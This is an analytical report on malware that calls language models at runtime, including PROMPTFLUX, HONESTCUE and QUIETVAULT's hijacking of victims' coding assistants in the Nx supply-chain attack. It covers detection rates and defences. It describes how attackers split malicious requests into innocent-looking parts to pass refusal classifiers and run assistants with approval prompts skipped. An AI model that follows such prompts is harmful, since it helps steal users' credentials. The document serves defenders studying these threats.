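PROMPTFLUX could also have stopped rewriting itself because Google withdrew the model. The program requests Gemini 1.5 Flash under a name ending in "latest". Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that this name always points to the newest stable release, which would protect the malware when Google retired an older one.

That protection may not have lasted long. According to Google's release notes for developers, the "latest" name pointed to the second version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, from September 2024, and Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Flash on 29 September 2025, five weeks before the researchers published their findings. The notes do not record whether the name then moved to a newer model. If it did not, any surviving copies of PROMPTFLUX lost their source of new code that day, whether or not anyone had acted against them. According to Google's cloud platform documentation,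 a request to a retired model typically returns an error.

The choice of model is also a weak clue to the program's age. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, four months before the researchers found PROMPTFLUX. The author may have started work before that release, or may have copied an old example, as MalTerminal's author could have done.

### HONESTCUE and its second stage

HONESTCUE uses Gemini for a smaller task. It sends a hard-coded prompt and receives source code in C#, a programming language common on Windows. It then compiles the code in memory with Microsoft's .NET software framework. The resulting program, the second stage, downloads and runs another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found some of these final payloads on the servers that the chat service Discord uses to deliver files.

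The group wrote that this approach leaves no payload on the disk, which is true of Gemini's code but not always of the malware that code downloads. In one version, the second stage saves the download as a temporary file before running it, so a scanner can examine the file. In another, it loads the download directly into memory. A third version only has Gemini write a program that displays a greeting, presumably to test whether the compiling worked.

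HONESTCUE is less fragile than PROMPTFLUX because its mistakes don't accumulate. It starts from the same prompt every time, so a faulty answer spoils only that run. If it ran hourly for a week and each answer had the same 0.99 probability of working, it would fail once or twice.

The group judged that the author was probably trying to hinder both file analysis and network monitoring. The file does not contain the code that downloads and runs the malware, and its request for that code goes to Google, which many companies' computers contact all day. This evasion is limited because the second stage still has to contact the server that holds the final payload, and the prompt plainly describes what the missing code does. That code is short and routine, so the author could easily have written it in advance.

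Google's reports disagree about what HONESTCUE does. The May 2026 edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as requesting VBScript techniques so that it can modify itself, nearly the same words the November 2025 edition used for PROMPTFLUX. This is almost certainly a mix-up, because a table in the May edition lists HONESTCUE under payload generation and PROMPTFLUX under dynamic modification. The February 2026 edition is the better guide to HONESTCUE because it is much more detailed and explicitly contrasts it with malware that uses a model to update itself.

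### A prompt that looks harmless

A model might refuse PROMPTFLUX's request because it mentions evading antivirus software, which HONESTCUE's prompt does not mention. Google Threat Intelligence Group was right to judge that HONESTCUE's prompt looks harmless by itself, because installers and automatic updaters routinely download a file and run it, and a programmer might send much the same request for ordinary reasons.

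A provider that judges each request separately has no good way to deal with this. Refusing turns away many legitimate programmers to inconvenience one malware author, who could find the same code in a textbook, but agreeing sometimes supplies part of an attack. A better classifier, the software that sorts acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, would not solve the problem, because the request doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases. The danger comes from the file the code will download, which Gemini never receives.

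The group expects more attackers to have a model write innocent-looking parts and then fit them into something malicious. It had made a related point about another case in November 2025, when it noted that a hacking group's questions to Gemini about security flaws would have been benign from someone taking part in a security competition.

Providers can learn more by examining an account's requests together. Malware with a hard-coded prompt sends exactly the same words each time, perhaps from many computers, which a person typing into a chatbot would be unlikely to do. Many legitimate applications also send a fixed prompt on behalf of thousands of users, so repetition could help a provider decide which accounts to examine, but it would be a poor reason to close one.

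The most useful evidence is likely to come from outside the conversation with the model. If a researcher finds a malicious file with an API key in it, the provider can trace the key to an account and reassess that account's harmless-looking requests. Google is unusually well placed to do this because it owns both Gemini and VirusTotal. A provider without its own malware collection would depend more on others to report such files.

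### What the evidence says about the authors

Google has not linked either program to a known group. The main clue to who is behind PROMPTFLUX is its file names, which imitate software that people in many countries and industries might want. Google Threat Intelligence Group associates such broad lures with criminals seeking money. This is thin evidence, because whoever wrote the program may have chosen the names to give a false impression of the intended victims, and a researcher building a realistic demonstration might choose the same ones.

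A single VirusTotal user submitted the HONESTCUE samples, many of which differed only slightly from one another. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) inferred that one person or a small group was improving the program step by step, possibly uploading each version to see which antivirus products detected it. The same user had also submitted Discord bots. GTIG concluded from these bots and the use of Discord to test payload delivery that the developer had only modest technical skill and was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

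The inference about a single developer is convincing, but the evidence does not show that the developer meant harm. PromptLock's uploaders were also testing their program, and they turned out to be academics. A student or professional tester could have left the same evidence as HONESTCUE's author. The group does not identify the final payloads. A working password stealer would point to a criminal, unlike a harmless test program.

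### Google's response

After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it. Google DeepMind used the findings to strengthen the classifiers and the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this enables Gemini to refuse to help with such attacks, but it published no test of how often Gemini refuses. In the February 2026 report, Google promises the same kinds of measures in general terms but describes no specific action against HONESTCUE.

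Training a model to refuse requests works better against PROMPTFLUX than against HONESTCUE. Teaching it to refuse requests for antivirus evasion is feasible, although this will sometimes frustrate people who test security products professionally. But a model that refused to write a simple downloader would be a worse programming tool, so closing accounts is the more practical defence against programs like HONESTCUE.

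An attacker may quickly replace a closed account, though. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a black market in stolen API keys. By May, it was reporting attackers who registered accounts automatically, exploited free trials and moved from one account to the next. Someone already uploading a series of slightly altered versions of HONESTCUE could have put a new key in the next one with little extra work.

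## QUIETVAULT: malware that uses the victim's own AI tools

QUIETVAULT is a credential stealer written in JavaScript that uses AI tools already set up on the victim's computer, so the attackers did not need their own account with an AI company. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as observed in operations. It steals tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. These tokens let a program act on a user's behalf. The malware then has the victim's AI tools search for other secrets, and publishes what it collects in a public GitHub repository.

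Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) identifies QUIETVAULT as the code that attackers put into Nx, a popular programming tool, in August 2025. Google's entry of November 2025 does not say how the malware reached its victims. Researchers could count many of the victims because the stolen data was public, whereas nobody has published a count of LameHug's victims.

### How the attackers poisoned Nx

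Developers use Nx to build JavaScript software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts its downloads at 4.6 million a week. The Nx team published new versions through GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traces the attack to a flaw in how one of these tasks started.

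According to Nx's *s1ngularity postmortem*, the attackers exploited the flaw to make the project's publishing task run a malicious script. The task had access to the team's npm token, which the script sent to the attackers. They used it to publish eight infected versions of the main package, along with infected versions of related packages. Each contained a script that npm runs automatically after installation, so installing or updating Nx was enough to run it.

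The packages were available for four hours on 26 August, according to Nx's summary of the incident, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), written for the security company StepSecurity, gives just over five hours. Google Cloud dates the attack to 24 August, but the other sources agree that the packages were released on the 26th.

The danger lasted longer than either figure. Nx Console, an extension for code editors, had been installing the infected versions automatically. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team discovered this more than three and a half hours after it had revoked its npm tokens. It released a corrected extension five hours later. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, reported in *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) that secrets appeared on GitHub over about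 15 hours. It inferred that developers were still using the infected package.

### Machines, accounts and secrets

QUIETVAULT created the public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The attackers therefore needed no server to receive the stolen data, but anyone who found the repository could read the data too. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* notes that the upload worked only if the victim's computer had GitHub's command-line program and the malware could use it to create a repository. An unknown number of other people may have run the malware without having any data uploaded.

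Wiz found that this first phase made public more than 2,000 different secrets from over 1,700 users. GitGuardian found 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of the secrets were still valid. It also found that 85 per cent of the infected systems ran macOS.

GitHub removed the repositories, but this did not cancel the stolen tokens, and Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. On 28 August attackers began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them owned by organisations, and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories, which contained 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, leaving about 5 per cent valid. In a third phase, from 31 August, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish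 over 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

Many employers did not know they were affected, because the first leaks appeared in employees' own accounts, outside company logs. Wiz warned more than 50 organisations, and most said this was the first they had heard of the problem.

Google Cloud describes an attack on one company that began when an employee opened a code editor with Nx Console, which updated itself and ran QUIETVAULT. Intruders used the stolen GitHub token to enter the company's GitHub account, and from there its Amazon cloud account, where they gained full administrator rights within 72 hours. They copied files, shut down working servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. An automated account with far too many permissions had made this possible.

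### What changes when the victim supplies the model

QUIETVAULT looks for three AI assistants: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon Q. It runs any it finds with a hard-coded prompt, in a mode meant to skip the usual requests for the user's approval. The assistant queries its provider's model, searches the disk and writes a list of files that may contain secrets. The malware's ordinary code then uploads those files.

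The request comes from the victim's account, so the malware needs no API key and the victim pays for any use of the model.

Coding assistants can read files and run commands, but this gives QUIETVAULT little extra access because it already runs with the developer's rights and could read most of the same files itself. The assistant mainly helps hide the search, since coding assistants normally search through files, while an unfamiliar script that searches a disk for passwords looks suspicious. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes this as an extension of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a computer.

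Wiz thought the technique might bypass detection, but it reported no test. The activity is also not fully disguised, because a package installer does not normally start an AI assistant and have it search a disk. Google Cloud advises companies to monitor assistants' logs and the commands that start the assistants as closely as they monitor administrators' tools. It also recommends keeping tokens in an encrypted store instead of plain text files, where an assistant could easily find them.

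The attackers gave up control of the model by relying on the victim's own AI tools. PromptLock's developers chose a model and could adapt their prompts to it, whereas the QUIETVAULT attackers had to write prompts for three tools with unknown settings and could not remove the providers' safeguards. They used at least three prompts during the attack. Wiz found that one of these, which presented the search as authorised security testing, caused models to refuse.

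### How often the AI step worked

Wiz and GitGuardian both examined the leaked data for traces of the AI tools. Wiz's sample covered over 1,000 cases.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one of the tools | About 50% of victims | 33% of systems |
| Refused | Almost a quarter of Claude requests, a similar share for Amazon Q, fewer for Gemini | "Many", with no rate |
| Failed for other reasons | No credit, faulty logins, approval still required, limits on which folders a tool could search | No breakdown |
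| Produced something | Files leaked in 250 cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the list of files |

Most of the AI tools in Wiz's sample were Claude. About 15 per cent of victims had Gemini and 5 per cent had Amazon Q, and some victims had more than one tool.

The two counts of success are hard to reconcile. Wiz's 250 cases are just under a quarter of its sample, which suggests that the AI step produced files on roughly half of the machines that had an AI tool. GitGuardian's figures imply that this step worked on about a quarter of such machines, or 9 per cent of all the systems GitGuardian studied. Wiz counted some users more than once because they had run the malware repeatedly, but this explains only a small part of the gap. On either count, the AI step produced no files for at least three-quarters of victims.

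Wiz's *s1ngularity*, its first report on the attack, accurately reported that the AI step had succeeded in hundreds of cases, but the number of failures makes that less impressive.

GitGuardian attributed much of the low success rate to refusals, but Wiz's breakdown suggests they were only part of the reason. If a quarter of GitGuardian's 366 systems had refused, that would account for about 92 of the 271 failures. Ordinary restrictions also contributed. By default, Gemini's tool could search only its working folder, which blocked almost a quarter of the requests it received.

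Even when a tool complied, it often searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

### What the AI found and what ordinary code stole

The AI step led QUIETVAULT to upload over 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, but they contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets. That is under 5 per cent of the 2,000 or more secrets Wiz reported in total, and would be at most about 9 per cent of the roughly 1,100 that GitGuardian found still valid. Most of the secrets from these files gave access to AI services or cloud platforms, so a few could have been valuable. Wiz had not found any successful theft of cryptocurrency credentials, although the first version of the prompt focused on them.

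QUIETVAULT used ordinary code to steal the GitHub and npm tokens, as well as environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and often include passwords. It needed a victim's GitHub token to create a repository, so everyone whose data appeared in one of these repositories had lost at least that token. The same tokens made the second phase possible. Most of the known damage would therefore have happened even if the malware had never contacted a model.

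Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, attributes more of the theft to AI than other accounts do, describing a case in which a local AI tool "helped locate and steal GitHub and NPM tokens". Wiz writes that the malware extracted those tokens directly, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's entry likewise says that the AI tools searched for other secrets. An assistant might have found another copy of a token in a file, but QUIETVAULT did not depend on this. Mandiant's broader judgement fits the Nx case better. It does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and it blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures.

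The attackers could probably have used a short script instead of AI for the search, because the first prompt already specified which folders to search and what kinds of file name to look for. A script would also have avoided failures caused by refusals or a lack of account credit. Wiz thought that AI offered flexibility and novelty but reduced consistency. A model would have been more useful if the task had required judging what unfamiliar files contained.

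### Later cases involving coding assistants

Kurmi called the Nx attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. Gooding and colleagues made the safer claim that it was "one of the first". Wiz groups it with a compromise of Amazon Q's developer extension, in which the attackers' payload also contained a prompt for a model.

Several attacks in 2026 exploited coding assistants without any reported query to a model. Some assistants have settings files that can run a command when a developer opens a project, without involving a model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that used such files to start the same malicious program through seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and the AI code editor Cursor, as well as tools unrelated to AI, such as npm.

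On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a group it links to North Korea, had used a similar technique against cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the attackers posed as recruiters, sent people to fake meeting pages, and asked them to run a supposed diagnostic script there. The attackers then changed the Claude Code settings in the companies' internal code repositories, so that starting Claude Code in one of them automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

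The altered settings trigger the download when Claude Code starts, so the attack does not need to query a model. Neither Cornelißen nor Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which quotes Google's report, describes such a query. The group also named its GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, to avoid attention.

In October 2026 attackers distributed a tampered version of the Claude Code extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the tampered version was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. Its malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension and tried to give the attackers remote access to the computer. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables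 that looked like credentials. The code did not query a model.

Two accounts of Google's September 2026 report are less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes Dustmaker, a credential stealer that plants or alters files in the hidden project folders of coding assistants, which helps it blend in with developers' normal activity. The article does not mention the malware querying a model. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says that malware from a group called TeamPCP included malicious prompts "used to execute commands surreptitiously". That suggests a model received the prompts, but ITPro does not say which model or whether it ran through a tool on the victim's machine.

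ITPro also reports that UNC6508, a China-linked group that targeted US medical facilities, hosted its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. ITPro does not say whether any malware queried the model.

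## What the cases share and where they differ

QUIETVAULT did more known damage than any other program that queries a model while it runs, but little of that damage came from the model. The table compares it with seven other cases, and the last column covers only the model's part of each program.

| Program | Who built it | Evidence of use | Model, and where it ran | The model's job | What would disable that job |
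|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | Sims, at HYAS | None; a demonstration | OpenAI's, hosted | Write a keylogger at each start | Loss of the API key |
| ChattyCaty | Shimony and Tsarfati, at CyberArk | None; a demonstration | OpenAI's, hosted | Write single functions, such as file encryption | Loss of the key, or of the server that checks the code |
| MalTerminal | Not known | None found | GPT-4, hosted by OpenAI | Write ransomware or a reverse shell | Loss of the key |
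| LameHug | APT28, according to CERT-UA and Google | Emails to Ukrainian officials; no published count of victims | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, hosted through Hugging Face | Write commands that survey the computer and copy documents | Loss of all its tokens, or a block on Hugging Face |
| PromptLock | Researchers at NYU | None; laboratory runs only | gpt-oss:20b, on a server run by the operator | Pick files and an attack, write the scripts and the ransom note | A block on that server |
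| PROMPTFLUX | Not known | None found | Gemini 1.5 Flash, hosted by Google | Rewrite the malware's own code | A closed account or a retired model |
| HONESTCUE | Not known; one person uploaded the samples | None found | Gemini, hosted by Google | Write a short program that fetches and runs other malware | A closed account |
| QUIETVAULT | Not known | Secrets taken from over 1,700 users | Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, through the victim's own tools | Search the disk for files that may hold secrets | A refusal, a missing tool, or an account without credit |

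Six of the eight use a hosted model with a key or token that the attacker or researcher supplied. Only LameHug and QUIETVAULT are reported to have reached real targets. Both steal data and use the model for fairly easy tasks. The programs that use a model for harder tasks, such as writing encryption code or rewriting an entire script, come from researchers or from authors whom nobody has linked to an attack. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but an attacker who needs results has good reason to use an unreliable model only for small tasks.

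If the model stopped responding, PROMPTFLUX could still install and copy itself, and QUIETVAULT could still steal GitHub and npm tokens. The other six programs would be nearly useless.

Most of the programs send the model no information about the victim. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* describes several kinds of AI-powered malware as all needing to submit stolen documents to an outside model for analysis. PromptLock does this, and QUIETVAULT's search probably does too. The other six send instructions that their developers wrote in advance, or in PROMPTFLUX's case perhaps the malware's own code, so a defence that looks for marked documents being sent to a model would miss them.

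### How much a query hides

Analysts say the main benefit of runtime queries is that they help malware evade detection. The file a scanner examines doesn't contain the harmful code, but it does contain the code that contacts the model and, usually, the prompt.

Querying a model also does less to hide malware if the model keeps giving the same answer. xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, based on a talk by its researcher Candid Wüest at Black Hat Europe 2025, reports that LameHug's commands were identical in 99 per cent of cases. The attackers had set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to 0.1. This low value made the answers predictable, so signatures for the commands still worked. xorlab does not give the number of trials behind its figure, but the low temperature makes the result believable.

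The attackers probably chose a low temperature because LameHug runs whatever commands the model returns. A higher temperature would have produced more varied commands, but probably also more that failed. Malware authors who vary the model's output to evade signatures have to accept some loss of reliability, unless they add a check like ChattyCaty's.

### What the detection tests measured

*The Infinite Mutation Engine* (2026) measured how much model-written malware varies. The researchers used two AI agents and the model Claude Opus 4.6 to generate and validate 200 malicious scripts for a four-stage attack, written in Lua, the language PromptLock uses. When the researchers asked for variety, a program that groups similar scripts left more than 88 per cent of them ungrouped because they had too little structure in common.

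The scripts were much more alike in what they did. For three of the four stages, models that compare the meaning of code put every variant in a single group. The scripts also had to work together as parts of one attack, and Claude had left the code that connects them unchanged, so one static signature for that code matched all 200. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* calls this kind of polymorphism "wide but shallow".

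The signature may work less well in practice than its perfect score suggests. A company that encounters the first script can't compare it with 200 related ones to find what they share, as researchers can. An attacker who read the study might also vary the connecting code, though this could break it. The signature helps only if a security product can examine the script, which is harder when the malware runs it in memory.

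*MalGEN* (2025) found much lower detection rates. It used several models to generate malware, then submitted the results to VirusTotal, which runs files through more than 75 antivirus engines. On average, 3.8 to 7.1 per cent of the engines flagged a sample, depending on the model that wrote it. The median was three to five engines.

These figures are lower than those for the ten existing malware programs in *LLMalMorph*. Between 59 and 83 per cent of VirusTotal's engines detected each of those programs before the researchers changed it. The gap doesn't show that malware is harder to detect when a model writes it. Antivirus companies had already had time to study the ten programs, whereas MalGEN's samples were new, and new malware tends to have low detection rates whoever wrote it. VirusTotal's engines also don't do everything that a full security product does on a customer's computer.

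According to xorlab, Outflank, which makes tools for testing defences, trained a model on malware by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for successful attempts), and about 8 per cent of the resulting samples got past Microsoft Defender. xorlab adds that the success rate drops quickly when malware has to evade several products.

A success rate of 8 per cent would be useful to an attacker who generates malware in advance. If each attempt had an independent 0.08 chance of success, the attacker would need 12 or 13 attempts on average and could make them all in private. The same rate would be poor for malware that generates its code on the victim's computer, because about 920 out of 1,000 protected computers would detect the attack, and any of them could alert the defenders. Attackers who want varied code therefore have more to gain from generating it before release than from querying a model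 at runtime.

None of these tests isolates the effect of querying a model, because none compares a program that requests its code from a model with an otherwise identical program that has the code built in.

### What stays visible, and what the query adds

Hutchins, who criticised PROMPTFLUX's design, argues that behavioural detection already deals with code that changes. He says in Scholes's article for the security company Expel, *AI malware: The claims are getting wilder, but the reality is more interesting* (2026), that the industry moved to behavioural detection because attackers could defeat a signature by changing "a couple of bytes". That overstates the change, because products still use signatures as well.

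Malware could try to vary its behaviour as well as its code. Wüest built an experimental program that did this by using a different method to survive a restart each time it ran. The frequent changes triggered security alerts. The program could also identify the security product on a computer and use published research to plan ways around it, but most of those methods no longer worked because the vendors had fixed the flaws.

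The query itself creates new evidence. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty (2025) in *AI Autopsy* that a program that contacts Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses it. If many people on the network use Gemini, defenders learn little from the destination and have to look at which program made the request, as one of Splunk's rules for LameHug does.

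Traffic to AI services will become a weaker sign of malware as more ordinary software calls them. The trojan Gilvarg investigated imitated such traffic without using a model, which shows that some attackers already expect it to go unnoticed. He suggests checking whether a request has the usual parts, such as a key and a model name. That would expose a crude imitation but not LameHug, whose requests are genuine.

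Keys and prompts in the file are another clue. A key alone is weak evidence, since SentinelLABS's search returned thousands of matches that were mostly harmless. Prompts are more revealing. xorlab notes that PromptLock's prompts give the model extremely detailed, step-by-step instructions, and that their fixed wording makes the program easier to detect.

Delays are harder for defenders to use as a sign of malware, because ordinary programs also wait for servers. But the malware has to wait for each answer, and PromptLock waits several times before it encrypts anything, which gives defenders more time to respond to an early warning sign, such as a program listing all of a user's files. A large model on the victim's own computer would be much more conspicuous, and xorlab expects that downloading and running one on a typical laptop would trigger alerts.

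### What the attacker gives up

In *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), the cloud security company Netskope tested whether model-written code works. Its researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo write scripts that check whether they are running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to examine malware. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer. The table shows passes out of 20.

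| Where the script ran | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine on a desktop computer | 10 | 12 |
| Amazon's cloud desktop | 3 | 2 |
| Physical computer | 18 | 18 |

The high scores on the physical computer mean little, because a script that always answered "not virtual" would pass there every time and fail everywhere else. The scores on Amazon's service are the most informative, and they show that the scripts rarely recognised a modern virtual machine.

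Both models were old when Netskope published the results in November 2025. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 on Amazon's service, where GPT-4 had passed 3. Reliability estimates based on 2023 models are therefore too low for the models attackers can now use.

Newer models have not removed the problem, though. Wüest used Grok 4 and other models in his experiment, and about 20 per cent of the generated code did not work, even at a temperature of 0.2. If an attack needs four scripts and each has an independent 0.8 chance of working, the chance that all four work is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. One retry for each script would raise this to 0.85, but only if the program could recognise every failure. Wüest found that having a second model check the code helped only slightly.

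A model may also refuse to write the code the malware needs, or return different code, a problem that hand-written functions avoid. Netskope found GPT-5 considerably harder to misuse than GPT-4. In one case, GPT-5 answered a malicious request with a "safer" script that did something else. This is worse for the attacker than an open refusal because the script runs, so the malware may not detect that it failed to do the job.

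Some attackers have already lost access to models because they depended on a provider. According to xorlab, all 283 keys in LameHug have been revoked, though Simonovich counted only about 270. Sancho told O'Flaherty that Google had disabled the keys in the malware it reported, so new infections were "already ineffective", and that he expected this to happen again. He was right about PROMPTFLUX, but he wrongly described all the samples as calling Gemini.

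Attackers who buy AI tools from criminals may still depend on commercial models. Sellers advertised Xanthorox, an AI toolkit for attackers, as a custom model that runs on its own servers. In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the toolkit relied on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it could identify.

Malware that needs a remote model also stops working without a connection. Ransomware with fixed code can encrypt a computer that has no internet access, but a copy of LameHug on the same computer would have no commands to run. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* tested whether a very small model inside the malware could replace the remote one. The researchers gave seven models two tasks, listing directories and writing a backdoor. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable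 numbers that make up a model). With the best instructions, it produced working code within five attempts in at least 99 per cent of trials.

This result is less impressive if the malware cannot detect which of the five attempts worked. The researchers therefore propose that the malware test the code before using it, as ChattyCaty did. They still consider the models too demanding for widespread use in malware. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* also tested seven small models and found only the largest, again with 1.5 billion parameters, good enough to use. That model's scripts varied because it was unstable, and the paper reports no sign of deliberate disguise.

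Price is not much of an obstacle. The scripts written by Claude cost less than $0.73 each, including validation.

### Whether this is a new phase

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations, and that this marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse". John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental but that it was "a step forward from hypothetical" and would soon be practical. His colleague Billy Leonard told Axios (*AI-powered malware is here*) that this was not the end of the world.

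Some people outside Google were more alarmed. In ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*, Nick Tausek of the security company Swimlane says that threats will become "significantly harder" to detect, predict and respond to, and that security teams have no recorded attack to guide them, although CERT-UA had described LameHug four months earlier. Tausek may have meant malware that adapts to each computer, which LameHug does not do, but no malware that capable had reached a victim.

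The critics' best argument is that attackers already have better methods. Hutchins told Scholes that tools for rewriting malware existed before AI, work very well and are sold in underground markets. He saw no reason to build "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI". Ruben Boonen, the IBM specialist who doubted that BlackMamba would help him, had made a similar point before the 2025 cases. He had seen no demonstration of AI enabling something that was impossible without it.

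Wüest adds that more than two and a half years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the first attack with malware of this kind. Researchers had published working designs within two months of the release, so the idea was available to attackers, but most of them evidently saw little use for it.

The argument that security products catch these programs easily is weaker. Martin Kraemer, an adviser at the security training company KnowBe4, told O'Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PromptLock and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Both programs had been public for about three months by then. Even allowing for the limits of VirusTotal's engines, it is not very reassuring if nearly half of the scanners still missed a widely reported credential stealer.

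The strongest argument for Google's side is LameHug combined with the rate at which models improve. With LameHug, a state-backed group took the technique from demonstrations into an espionage campaign, and GPT-5 passed a test that GPT-4 had almost always failed. PROMPTFLUX's faults are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a competent author could build with a newer model. Leonard also worried that attackers could download models and weaken their safeguards, which Google can't prevent.

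In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen experimental AI techniques produce "revolutionary paradigm shifts in the threat landscape", though it predicted more experiments. This assessment is compatible with the November report, which said attackers had started to use the technique but already called the malware nascent. Unit 42 also sees attackers testing malware that calls a model, but no meaningful shift in capabilities.

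The evidence in November was still too weak to justify the word "phase." Google listed five programs and marked three as observed in operations, but one of those, FRUITSHELL, does not query a model. For the other two, LameHug and QUIETVAULT, there is no evidence that the query made the attack more successful than ordinary code would have. Hultquist's "step forward from hypothetical" is a fair description of these two cases.

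Google's reporting later in 2026 gives better grounds for concern about AI in hacking generally. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* summarises one report in which attackers used a model to find an unknown flaw in a widely used web administration tool. This differs from malware that needs a model every time it runs, because the attackers needed the model to find the flaw.

### How the record took shape

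Four of the eight programs, MalTerminal, PromptLock, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, were discovered through files on VirusTotal. Experiments are probably overrepresented among uploads there. Unit 42 found that many of its AI-related samples were demonstrations or tests by security teams. Some files had been in folders with names such as "research" or "analysis". Companies also upload publicly reported malware to check their own defences, so submissions can rise after an announcement even if there has been no new attack. Unit 42 reduced this effect by counting each distinct file once.

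The known cases also depend on what researchers search for. According to Axios, Google's researchers discovered PROMPTFLUX by looking through uploads for code that contacted Gemini. That search would miss a program that uses only DeepSeek. Gemini's prominence among the known cases may therefore be due as much to Google's searches as to attackers' preferences.

Providers also have their own request logs, which can show how often a program queried the model and link several samples to one account. But a provider has logs only for its own service, not for models that attackers run themselves, and it may not recognise a request as harmful if the prompt looks as ordinary as HONESTCUE's. Provider logs are therefore likely to undercount the better hidden programs. A provider can also mistake a researcher's test for an attack, because the requests may be identical.

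Incident response, the investigation of actual break-ins, gives the best evidence of use. CERT-UA, for example, could connect LameHug to real emails and recipients. But investigators usually become involved only after someone notices a problem, so they miss intrusions that nobody notices. If the malware ran its generated code in memory, the code may be gone before they arrive, and they may never learn that a model wrote it. Incident response therefore also undercounts, except in the case of QUIETVAULT, which published the stolen data where anyone could count it.

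Security companies also collect data from their customers' computers. Unit 42 looked for 405 known files and reported that its parent company's products blocked every attempt to deliver one to a customer. Because the search matched only those exact files, it would miss a version of PROMPTFLUX that had rewritten itself, as well as malware that nobody had yet identified. The method is good for showing that a known file is rare, but it can undercount a family whose files change.

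The companies' commercial interests can lead them to exaggerate the threat or play it down. A company with a new product has reason to describe a new danger, and one "first-ever" announcement can make a test file look like a trend. Established vendors have reason to say that their existing products already work. Expel, xorlab and Trend Micro all sell security products or services, so Hutchins, Wüest and Sancho also have a commercial interest. Readers can check their technical arguments against the samples, which is usually impossible with a claim that a product blocks everything.

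Exaggerated claims can affect decisions before anyone corrects them. Scholes describes a research paper that called the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak AI-powered. Hutchins, who had stopped the outbreak, was among those who pointed out that it happened years before ChatGPT. The publisher withdrew the paper, but executives had already used it to justify security spending.

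## How close these programs come to being AI agents

Most malware that queries a model is far from an AI agent, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. LameHug, for example, sends two fixed requests and runs whatever the model returns. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that has Gemini operate the phone's screen, comes closest. Attackers have also started running agents from servers, with no prompt or model on the computers they attack. These agents have stolen far more than PROMPTSPY is reported to have stolen.

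### Four questions about the model's role

Four questions help to separate an agent from a program that only uses a model:

- Does the model receive information about the machine?
- Does it choose what to do next?
- Does the result go back to the model?
- Who sets the goal?

If the disk filled up while an AI agent was copying documents, the agent would send the error to its model, which might choose another disk or compress the files. Malware built around one fixed request would crash or carry on regardless, because it sends no second request that could include the error. Its author wrote the prompt before the malware reached any computer, so the prompt cannot describe the infected one. The prompt also names the task, so the model decides only how to carry it out.

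The table applies the questions to the main cases and to EyeSpy, the 2023 demonstration that recorded a user's screen, clipboard or microphone.

| Program | Model receives the machine's state | Model chooses the action | Result returns to the model | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | No | No | No | The author |
| ChattyCaty | No | No | No; a failed test only triggers another request | The author |
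| EyeSpy | Yes, the running programs | Yes, from a short list | Only error messages | The author |
| MalTerminal | No | No | No | The user, from a menu |
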